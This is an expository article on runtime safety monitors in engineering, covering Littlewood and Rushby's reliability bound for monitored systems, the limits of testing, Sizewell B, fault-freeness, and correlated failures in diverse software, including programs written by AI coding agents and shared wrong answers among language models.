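# Safety monitors: how a system's reliability depends on whether its monitor is free of faults

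## What a safety monitor is and why a second system is used

A safety monitor is a simple device or program that checks a more complex system against a few explicit safety requirements while that system runs, and raises an alarm when the system breaks one. The alarm triggers a prearranged action that brings the machine to a safe condition. Some aircraft subsystems have such monitors. Nuclear plants and some heart pacemakers use a similar arrangement, in which a simple hardware system backs up the software that normally does the job.

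A second system adds another line of defence, which usually improves safety, and it can also help to show that a machine is safe enough to use. Whoever licenses a dangerous machine needs good grounds, before it enters service, for believing that it will hardly ever fail, and such grounds are hard to find for a large body of software. Bev Littlewood of City University in London and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, developed the theory that connects monitors with this problem. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed that the chance of a dangerous failure is at most the chance that the complex system fails multiplied by the chance that the simple monitor contains a fault. This result holds only under certain conditions, which account for most of the difficulty.

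### The parts of the arrangement

A drone that carries parcels across a city might have an autopilot that plans a route, picks out obstacles in camera images, corrects for wind and trades speed against battery charge. The program is long, and its developers wouldn't claim that it has no mistakes. The aviation authority allows the drone to fly only inside one fixed block of airspace, because an airport's approach path lies just beyond the edge. The autopilot has a map of the block and normally keeps the drone well inside it.

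A second computer on board only monitors the drone's distance from the edge of the block. Several times a second it reads the drone's position and calculates the distance to the nearest edge. If that distance is less than a margin of, say, 50 metres, the computer raises an alarm, which passes control of the motors to a small controller that can only brake, hover and descend. The margin gives this controller room to stop the drone before it crosses the edge.

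The autopilot is the *operational system*, which does the complex work and which everyone assumes will sometimes fail. The second computer is the *monitor*, and the small controller is the *fallback*. The three together form the *compound system*, and the safety of the aircraft on the approach path depends on its reliability. The monitor does not fly the drone, and its code contains nothing about parcels, batteries or wind.

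Other writers use other names. Littlewood and Rushby describe a "monitored architecture" with an operational channel and a monitor channel. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the simpler system a guard and discuss it under runtime verification, the field of computer science concerned with checking programs as they run. For self-driving cars, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, use the terms nominal channel and safety supervisor. They regard the safety monitor as a variant of the older Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs until a monitor switches control to a simpler one that engineers can vouch for. Engineers also use the terms doer and checker, or run-time assurance. These names mostly describe the same idea, but they do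 not always cover the same parts of the system. The safety supervisor of Törngren and colleagues includes the fallback as well as the monitor, because it both detects the trouble and drives the car out of it.

### Faults, failures and how to count them

A *fault* is a defect in design or implementation that can cause a failure. A *failure* is an event in which a system violates a safety requirement it is responsible for. Suppose a programmer reversed a sign in the part of the autopilot that corrects for strong westerly wind. The fault is present from the first flight, but it causes no failure until the drone flies near the eastern edge on a windy day. Then the correction pushes the drone outward, the distance drops below 50 metres, and the autopilot has failed. Bloomfield and Rushby include a step between fault and failure, which their field calls an error. An error is a wrong value inside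 the machine, which another mechanism may still catch and correct before it has any effect outside.

Parts also break. Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their calculation because, they say, engineers understand them better than design faults and they contribute less.

Software does not wear out, and this makes it slightly odd to speak of the probability that it will fail. Given the same input in the same internal state, a program does the same thing every time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, answer that the randomness comes from the world outside, which supplies the inputs. If a program reads $K$ inputs an hour, and each has the same small chance $p$ of setting off a failure, then the chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

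$$1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt}.$$

One example is a flight computer that reads ten inputs a second and whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. It reads 360,000 inputs during the flight, so the chance of failure on any one of them must stay below about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

Engineers state such a figure differently depending on whether the system waits until it is needed or runs continuously. A reactor's shutdown system waits, perhaps for months, until something goes wrong in the plant. Each time it must act is a *demand*, and the natural measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. The drone's autopilot controls the machine from take-off to landing, so the natural measure for it is a *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability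 for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends the same division and also uses reactor shutdown as its example of a system measured by demands. Engineers can convert between the two measures if they know how often demands arrive. For example, a shutdown system that fails on one demand in a thousand, in a plant that produces one demand a year, will on average let a dangerous event through once in a thousand years.

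The last term is the *safe state*, a condition in which the machine can remain and the danger has passed or at least stopped growing. Examples are a reactor that has shut down, a train that has stopped and a drone on the ground. For self-driving cars, Törngren and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "minimal risk condition". The caution is justified, since a car that simply stops in the fast lane or in a tunnel may make things worse. An airliner in mid-flight cannot reach a safe state quickly.

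### What testing can establish

For a large passenger aircraft, the usual target is $10^{-9}$ per hour for each kind of failure that could bring the aircraft down. Littlewood and Rushby relay the arithmetic behind this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about $10^7$ hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically, there are a hundred possible catastrophic failures. The regulator wants none of them to happen in the life of the fleet, so each can have a rate of at most about $10^{-9}$ per hour.

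The obvious way to check such a figure is to run the system for a long time and count the failures. Unfortunately a clean record proves very little. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who watches a program run for $t_0$ hours without a failure and who knows nothing else about it. They assume that failures arrive at some constant but unknown rate $\lambda$. Before the test, the observer gives all values of $\lambda$ equal weight. After it, each value has a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, because a high rate would probably have produced a failure by now. Averaging the chance of surviving another $t$ hours, $e^{-\lambda t}$, over these weights gives

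$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, the formula gives one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running another thousand without failing. The chance of a failure in the next hour is $1/(t_0+1)$, so showing that this chance is as low as $10^{-9}$ requires observing about $10^9$ hours of operation without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this to around 115,000 years, and even with 1,000 copies of the system running in parallel, the test would take well over a century.

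Littlewood and Strigini accept that people may object to how the formula represents ignorance, but the gap between the reliability such systems need and what tests can show is several orders of magnitude, too large for these objections to close. They also show that an observer who starts with an opinion needs to be largely convinced already. If the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing, the observer has to more or less believe that the system meets this requirement before the test begins.

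Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in 1993 using classical statistics. They calculated the expected wait for one failure of a system that has a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. The wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with ten thousand. Even then, one failure is far too little data for a decent estimate of the failure rate.

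Repairing faults as they turn up does not solve the problem either. The faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain cause failures so rarely that they take a long time to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused a problem only about once in 5,000 years of running.

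Computers have become much faster since 1993. Looking back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but say that other doubts then become the main concern, such as whether the simulated conditions match real ones and whether the program that marks each test as passed or failed is correct. They also complain that readers had credited them with a fixed limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, when their point was that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. As a rough figure, Littlewood and Rushby think that tests can give strong evidence for a probability of failure on demand down to about $10^{-4}$, if the test cases occur in the same proportions as in real operation.

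Airliners are nevertheless certified, and their safety record suggests that the certificates are deserved. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that certification never relied on testing alone. Assessors also examine the software's design and construction until they are confident that it has few or no faults, which makes test results stronger evidence. By their account, an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, and then sees it run for $n$ hours without failure, can expect about $10n$ more failure-free hours. A manufacturer can therefore begin with a claim about the first year of service, perhaps $10^5$ hours for the few aircraft then flying, support it with $10^4$ hours of tests, and extend it as experience accumulates.

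All of this depends on the confidence that came before the tests, which gets harder to justify as a program grows. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised Britain's nuclear regulators, described the reliability that anyone can demonstrate for software as "quite modest". It also warned that even surprisingly small programs probably contain design faults. This warning matters to anyone who means to rely on a monitor, which is also a small program.

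### Sizewell B

The problem became a practical one at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the east coast of England. Its protection system monitors the plant and shuts the reactor down when measurements go outside their limits. The theory in the 2012 paper grew out of an assessment of this system in the early 1990s, in which one of the paper's two authors took part.

Sizewell B has two such systems, and the primary one runs on software. It does much more than shut down the reactor, including extensive tests of its own hardware, so its program came to about 100,000 lines. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that a program of that size was entirely correct, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no higher than $10^{-3}$. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and needs no software. If either system signals a shutdown, the reactor shuts down.

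The software worried people at the time. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a ministerial answer of October 1991, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to its operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The inspectorate wanted to see excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype onwards.

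Both systems also had protection against broken parts. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes four redundant channels in each, and each system acted when any two of its channels agreed. This voting copes well with a dead sensor or a burnt-out circuit, but it does not protect against a design fault shared by all four channels.

According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, the protection system as a whole needed a probability of failure on demand of $10^{-7}$. With the software at $10^{-3}$, the secondary system had to supply the remaining factor of ten thousand. But in Hansard (1989), the official record of the British Parliament, a minister explained that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults". (By a fault he meant something going wrong in the plant, such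 as a leak, not a defect in a program.) So the reactor had only its software to protect it against the rarest events, and presumably their rarity had to compensate for the lack of a second system.

For the events that both systems covered, one could not in general estimate how often each fails and multiply the two figures, because two systems that face the same events tend to have trouble with the same ones. Littlewood and Rushby saw another way to use the secondary system, which was so simple that one might claim it had no design faults. A regulator would hardly accept this claim as certain, but might accept it with high confidence. One could then express the remaining doubt as a probability and combine it with the figure for the software. They present this as something that might have been possible at Sizewell B, and do not suggest that the plant got its licence that way.

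### From two shutdown systems to a monitored system

Engineers call the Sizewell arrangement a *one-out-of-two system*, in which either of two channels can bring the whole to a safe state. Both channels exist only for safety. They are meant to respond to the same demands, and a dangerous failure occurs only if both miss the same one.

In the drone, only the autopilot does the flying, and it flies continuously rather than waiting for a demand. It may occasionally break a safety requirement. The danger is that the monitor raises no alarm when this happens, which is a *missed violation*, or what Littlewood and Rushby call a Type 1 failure. Because the autopilot operates continuously, their result for monitored systems starts from the failure rate of the operational system and gives a failure rate for the whole, whereas their result for Sizewell uses failures per demand.

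At Sizewell, either system could shut the reactor down when nothing was wrong, but on the drone only the monitor can raise a *false alarm* (a Type 2 failure). Adding a monitor therefore introduces a kind of failure that the autopilot alone did not have.

A monitor's alarm also achieves less than the action of a reactor protection system, which puts the reactor straight into its safe state. The alarm's only immediate effect is that the rest of the machine stops obeying the operational system. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as turning a malfunction into a loss of function. Taking control of the motors away from a drone's autopilot does not by itself make the drone safe, so something else has to take over the lost function. On an aircraft this can be another of the duplicate systems it carries anyway, and on the drone it is the fallback.

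Finally, the two parts of a monitored system are likely to have more in common than two separate shutdown systems do. If the drone's monitor and autopilot take their position from the same satellite receiver, and the receiver is wrong by 200 metres, the autopilot can fly out of the permitted block while the monitor calculates that the drone is still well inside it. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes both systems fail together. This can happen even if the monitor's program contains no mistakes, so Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for shared parts to their estimate of the failure rate.

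## What it means to call a monitor fault-free

Littlewood and Rushby call a system "perfect" if it will never violate a critical safety requirement, however much it is used. They assume that such failures can occur if and only if the system contains faults, so a perfect system is a *fault-free* one. The drone's monitor is fault-free if, in every situation that could arise in use, it would raise the alarm when the autopilot brings the drone within 50 metres of the edge of its block. The monitor would still be fault-free if the same computer printed every date wrongly in a log for the maintenance crew, because a wrong date endangers nobody on the approach path.

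Littlewood and Rushby admit that the word "perfect" has many unwanted connotations, and they call a system "possibly perfect" because nobody can be certain that it is perfect. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) prefer the plainer term "fault-free". Both terms apply to the monitor's whole design, including the parts that are not software, but not to anything the monitor shares with the autopilot.

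A monitor can be fault-free in one respect and faulty in another. A monitor that always sounds its alarm never misses a violation, but its false alarms make it useless. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give a monitor two probabilities of imperfection, one for missed violations and one for false alarms. Only the first enters their bound on dangerous failures.

Whether a monitor is fault-free also depends on where it is used. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) ties the claim to a specific operating environment. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) counts as faults only defects that would violate a safety requirement in the intended use. How often each demand occurs makes no difference, because a fault-free monitor handles all of them. The claim therefore still holds when a product is put to a new use, as long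 as the range of demands and the required responses stay the same. A failure rate does not carry over so easily, because it depends on how often the difficult demands occur.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, find it plausible that a program of a few lines that compares one sensor reading with a threshold and outputs yes or no is fault-free, if its makers have checked it very thoroughly. They give large telephone exchanges and popular word processors a negligible chance of being fault-free.

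### Reliability, correctness and proof

Reliability concerns how often a system fails. A monitor that misses one violation in a million is very reliable, but it is not fault-free. The difference matters most over a long service life. Bertolino and Strigini treat a program's history as an experiment that starts with its development, which produces either a fault-free program or a faulty one. The program then faces $T$ independent demands. If $q$ is the probability that the program is faulty, and a faulty program fails on each demand with probability $\theta$, then

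$$P(\text{no failure in } T \text{ demands}) = (1-q) + q\,(1-\theta)^T.$$

As $T$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays constant, so the chance of completing any length of service without a failure is at least $1-q$. Without the first term, that chance would keep falling as $T$ grows. Bertolino and Strigini assume that all the airliners of one type make 3.6 million flights between them, and a system that fails on one flight in ten million has only about a 70 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. To be 90 per cent sure that it never fails, an assessor must show a probability of failure on demand of about $10^{-5}$ or less. A 90 per cent probability that the system is fault-free gives at least the same assurance.

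That assurance doesn't cover how the program behaves in the other tenth of cases. Bertolino and Strigini mention the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, which its makers delivered with a defect certain to cause the loss of the mission. They want realistic tests even for software its developers believe is fault-free, since a single such test would expose a defect that serious.

Correctness means agreement with a specification, which for most software contains a great many detailed requirements. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the word for this reason. A monitor can depart from its specification harmlessly, as with the wrong dates, and it can follow the specification exactly and still miss a violation because the specification is wrong. The meaning of "fault" varies, though. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a subcontractor who only wants to show that it delivered what the contract specified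 may define faults by the contract, even if the contract was wrong.

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is good evidence that the program is fault-free, but the specification may be wrong. Bertolino and Strigini add that even a flawless proof is about abstract objects, such as the text of a program and a formal statement of what it should do. The drone carries a physical computer, whose behaviour also depends on things the proof leaves out.

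### What the product result needs from the definition

The definition is this strict because Littlewood and Rushby want to multiply the operational system's chance of failing by the monitor's probability of imperfection. The multiplication is valid only if the property they assign to the monitor has three attributes.

Calling a monitor fault-free must mean that it cannot fail on any demand. The compound system can then fail dangerously only when the monitor is not fault-free, so the calculation can leave out every case in which it is. High reliability is not enough, because even a very reliable monitor occasionally misses a violation.

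Being fault-free must also be a property of the monitor as a whole, not of its response to one demand. If the monitor works on a particular occasion, that also rules out failure, but whether it works may depend on the occasion. A gust that makes the autopilot fail may be the kind of event that the monitor handles badly, so learning of the autopilot's failure would change the probability that the monitor works. But whether the monitor contains a fault anywhere was settled before take-off. If the probability of such a fault is known, learning that the autopilot has failed in a gust gives no reason to change it.

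Finally, the monitor must have a fixed chance of being fault-free. Littlewood and Rushby explain this with a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, however much they study it. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. Someone who doubts that the coin is fair has *epistemic* uncertainty, which they can reduce by tossing it many times. In the derivation of the product, whether the monitor is faulty is like the result of a toss. It has a definite chance, even if nobody knows what that chance is.

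Littlewood and Rushby use a valid proof of correctness as evidence when they estimate a monitor's probability of imperfection, but they don't make it part of the definition. Having a valid proof is a property of the monitor as a whole, but a program with one can still fail if its specification is flawed, and more work could reveal such a flaw.

### Two readings of the probability of imperfection

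The monitor's program is already on a chip in the drone. As Zhao says, a single program is either perfect or not, so a probability of 0.01 that it contains a fault can look meaningless. More work could also reveal a fault, so it is not obvious why uncertainty about the program should count as a fixed chance.

Littlewood and Rushby reply that chance entered when the developers produced the program. The developers might have written many different programs for the monitor's task, and the probability of each depended on the difficulty of the task and the methods of development and checking. The *probability of imperfection* is the total probability of the programs that contain a fault. If a thousand comparable teams wrote a monitor for the drone by the same process, and five of the monitors contained a fault, the probability would be about 0.005. It would be higher for a harder task and lower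 with better methods. Butler and Finelli similarly explained the randomness of software failure by the inputs a program receives, whereas Littlewood and Rushby's probability concerns which program was written.

On this reading, the number describes a development process. Zhao concludes that the product result then describes the average over many systems, whereas an assessor usually wants to know about one particular system. The population is also hypothetical, since nobody commissions a thousand monitors. The same company's past products might be used instead, but Strigini and Povyakalo point out that the new product may be unlike the old ones, and that nobody can be certain the old ones were fault-free, only that they survived close scrutiny and ran for a long time without trouble. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting the relevant statistics, and fifteen years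 later Strigini and Povyakalo still described such evidence as not widely available.

The other reading needs no population. The probability of imperfection is an assessor's degree of belief that there is at least one demand on which the monitor fails. People have no trouble giving odds of one in four that a card lying face down is a heart, although the card's suit is already settled. Zhao puts this into the mathematics with a quantity $I$ that is 0 if the monitor is fault-free and 1 if it is not. If the operational system fails on a demand with probability $p_A$, the compound system fails with probability at most $p_A \times I$. This is zero with a fault-free monitor, and with a faulty one it is no better than the operational system alone. Suppose that an assessor knows that $p_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and is 99 per cent sure that $I$ is 0. Averaging over the two possibilities gives a bound of $10^{-5}$,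 the same product as before. (In practice nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, and doubts about the two systems may be connected.)

In one paper, Littlewood and Rushby use the frequency reading when they derive the product and the degree-of-belief reading when they discuss what numbers an assessor might put into it. The arithmetic looks similar for both, but the relevant evidence differs. Inspecting a program or proving things about it gives direct evidence of whether that program has a fault, but learning how often a process produces faulty programs requires experience of many programs. Zhao also notes that an assessor can sensibly be 90 per cent confident that a process yields fewer than one faulty monitor in a thousand, but that it makes no sense to be 90 per cent confident in one's own degree of belief.

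A regulator who must license one particular drone seems to need the degree of belief. But two assessors can read the same file and assign different probabilities, and only a failure of the monitor would show which of them judged better.

### Four cases that test the definition

**A bug in code that can never run.** Suppose one branch of the monitor's program divides by zero, but no input can make the program enter that branch. A reviewer would be right to object, but the monitor is fault-free because the mistake cannot cause a failure. A branch may also be unreachable only in one particular use. For example, the program might treat longitudes west of Greenwich as negative numbers and have a reversed sign in the code that handles them. This does no harm while the drone's block lies wholly to the east. If the operator moves the drone to a city in the west, the monitor has a fault even though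 nobody has changed the program, because the claim that it was fault-free covered only the demands that could arise in the original location.

A monitor can meet its specification and still have a fault, because the specification may be wrong. For example, an engineer translating the safety requirement into formal language might write 50 feet instead of 50 metres. A program that implements this exactly is correct by its specification and may have a valid proof, but it is not fault-free, since it does not react until the drone is about 15 metres from the edge. In a longer report on the same work, Littlewood and Rushby count such mistakes towards the monitor's probability of imperfection and say they are generally the main hazard in formal specification. They place doubt about the safety requirement itself among the causes of failure common to the autopilot and the monitor. If the aviation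 authority drew the edge of the block in the wrong place, both will use the wrong line.

It is not always clear whether a monitor has failed. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor reset part of the aircraft's electronics, and their instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby say that this monitor did not fail, because it checked what its designers had required it to check. Yet earlier in the same paper they take the safety requirements to be "what they should have been", and by that standard the alarm arguably was a failure. They separate the question of whether a monitor performs its required check correctly from the question of how well that check matches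 the danger it stands for. The match varies from one occasion to the next, so they treat it as a matter of reliability rather than as part of being fault-free, which is a property of the monitor as a whole. A monitor can therefore be fault-free and still check the wrong thing.

A monitor with a fault that shows once in $10^{12}$ demands is not fault-free, even if the fault never appears in use. Bertolino and Strigini imagine a car model that makes three billion trips in its life. If each trip counts as one demand, such a fault has about a 0.3 per cent chance of ever appearing. The product result still gives the monitor no credit, because Littlewood and Rushby assume that a faulty monitor fails whenever the operational system does. This assumption is harsh but conservative. No feasible test could distinguish a failure rate of one in $10^{12}$ from zero, and Strigini and Povyakalo suggest a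 looser notion, "quasi-fault-freeness", for systems whose failure probability is zero or very close to it.

If a monitor is observed to fail even once, the probability that it is fault-free drops to zero, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole monitor. Strigini and Povyakalo see this fragility as an advantage because it matches normal engineering practice. When a product with a reputation for being free of design faults fails, engineers normally take it out of service and correct it, which makes it a new product that needs a new claim.

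Suppose that a year after the drone entered service, a reviewer discovers that the proof of the monitor's program relied on an invalid step. The monitor hasn't changed and may well be fault-free, since a statement can be true even if its proof is invalid. Littlewood and Rushby report that other people found flaws in some of Rushby's own formal specifications, but that none of these flaws invalidated the theorems he had claimed. On the degree-of-belief reading, the assessor's probability of imperfection should rise when the reviewer reports the error, and fall again if someone repairs the proof. On the frequency reading, the probability is the share of faulty monitors that the development process produces, careless proofs included. The discovery doesn't change that share and only helps to estimate it.

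## Why the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems cannot be multiplied

The failure probabilities of two ordinary systems, each with faults, cannot be multiplied to find how often both fail together. Suppose a plant has two shutdown systems in a one-out-of-two arrangement, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying the two figures would suggest that both fail together only once in a million demands. Ordinary testing can support a claim of one in 1,000, so if the multiplication were valid, ordinary testing of each system would also support the one-in-a-million claim, and nobody would need a fault-free monitor.

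The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently, so that learning of one failure does not change the chance of the other. In general,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}),$$

where the last factor is the chance that B fails on a demand on which A has failed. Knowing that each system fails once in 1,000 demands does not determine this factor. If B fails on exactly the same demands as A, the factor is 1 and the second system adds nothing. If the two never fail on the same demand, it is 0 and the pair never fails.

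The idea of duplicating software comes from hardware, where duplication works well. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, engineers generally accept that parts that wear out fail independently, but this does not follow directly for software. Two pumps of the same make usually wear out at different times, whereas a single demand can expose design faults in both shutdown systems.

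### Demands that are hard for both systems

Some demands are harder to handle than others. A very slow leak, for example, might barely change the plant's readings. Suppose that 10 per cent of demands are hard, and that systems A and B each fail on 1 per cent of the hard demands and on no others. Each system then fails on $0.1 \times 0.01 = 10^{-3}$ of all demands. If their failures on hard demands are unrelated, both fail on $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}$ of all demands, which is ten times the product of their separate failure probabilities. This is because A fails only on hard demands, so once A has failed, the chance that B fails too is one in 100, not one in 1,000.

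The error grows as the difficulty becomes more concentrated. In every row of this table, each system on its own fails on one demand in 1,000.

| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that each system fails on a hard demand | Both fail | Ratio to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | $10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| 10% | 1% | $10^{-5}$ | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | $10^{-4}$ | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100% | $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 |

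Eckhardt and Lee put this idea into a mathematical model in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to systems built by different methods. Let $X$ be a demand chosen at random from those that arise in use. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that a program written by method A fails on the particular demand $x$. This is the difficulty function of method A, and its average over all demands, $p_A$, is the probability of failure on demand. Method B has a difficulty function $\theta_B$ with average $p_B$. If the two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a given demand $x$ is $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$. Averaging this over the demands gives

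$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)] = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)\big).$$

The covariance is the average of $(\theta_A(X)-p_A)(\theta_B(X)-p_B)$. It is positive when demands that are unusually hard for one method tend to be unusually hard for the other. If both teams use the same method, it becomes the variance of a single difficulty function, which is never negative and is zero only if all demands are equally hard. In the example above, the variance is $9 \times 10^{-6}$, and adding the product of the failure probabilities, $10^{-6}$, gives a probability of $10^{-5}$ that both programs fail. Programs can therefore fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities, even if the teams that wrote them never communicate.

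The covariance is negative when the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose again that each system fails on 1 per cent of its hard demands, and that these make up 10 per cent of all demands, but that the two sets of hard demands differ. If the sets do not overlap, the pair never fails, and the covariance is $-10^{-6}$, which exactly cancels the product of the two failure probabilities. If 1 per cent of all demands are hard for both, as expected by chance, the pair fails with probability $10^{-6}$, and multiplying the two probabilities happens to give the right answer.

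Designers try to keep the overlap small. Littlewood and Rushby mention that nuclear plants commonly use protection channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, in the hope that if one channel handles an event badly, another will handle it well. However, nobody can observe a difficulty function directly, because it describes all the programs that a method might have produced. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the models show a benefit from diversity under plausible assumptions but do not give its size for any particular pair of systems.

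### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. It concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and each program had a different set so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

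Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. On more than 99.9 per cent of the cases, 23 of the programs were right, including six that never failed, while the worst program failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 cases of joint failure, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

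About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of coincidences would have been less than 0.01. Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, and their answers were surprisingly similar.

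They did not blame the specification, which other researchers had used in an earlier experiment and which had since been corrected. They also answered the objection that student work on a small problem is unrealistic. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others, and a million unusual events represent about twenty years of operation if a real radar system meets one every ten minutes. They accepted that the result might not extend to other applications. The programs were also short, between 327 and 1,004 lines.

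Supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper as if it had condemned the whole method. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that the experiment examined one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The original paper also warns that rejecting this hypothesis does not mean that N-version programming is ineffective.

According to the published counts, adding a second program would have helped considerably. The average program failed on about 702 of the million cases, and two programs picked at random both failed on an average of about 13. If one correct program was enough, the second program would therefore have cut the failures by a factor of about 54. If the programs had failed independently, it would have cut them by a factor of nearly 2,000, to fewer than one in a million cases.

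But these are averages, and an operator has to rely on one particular pair. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, written in California, failed on every one of them. Program 20 was right on 99.9 per cent of all cases, but it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Littlewood and Rushby see the same difficulty in industrial experience. The flight control systems of Airbus aircraft use diverse software and have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure where diversity was in use. This is good evidence that diversity helps, but it takes years of service to gather and is hard to turn into a figure.

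### Programs written by AI

AI has made it cheap to write the same program many times. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment using its original specification, but had the programs written by AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests.

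On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Changing the programming language often made no difference. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

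Ron and colleagues also simulated majority votes among every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, a reduction of two thirds. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have removed almost all the failures, leaving an average of about 0.3, a figure calculated from their expected count. They regard the result as a practical success, and it is one for a developer who wants fewer errors, but it does not justify multiplying failure probabilities in a safety case.

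Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which covered 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages rather than a single specification. On ordinary inputs, 65.9 per cent of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest size that a problem permits, the figure was 71.8 per cent. This is a problem for safety systems, which often have to act in unusual conditions. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and only 24 per cent when one model had written all five. Changing the instructions to the model, including asking for an unconventional solution, had almost no effect on the dependence.

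### Shared errors among AI models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often AI models give the same wrong answers. They used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second, compared with 33 and 13 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

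These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often both are wrong. They matter most where a system detects errors by comparing two answers, because two identical wrong answers raise no alarm. They also matter for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that one of the models had given.

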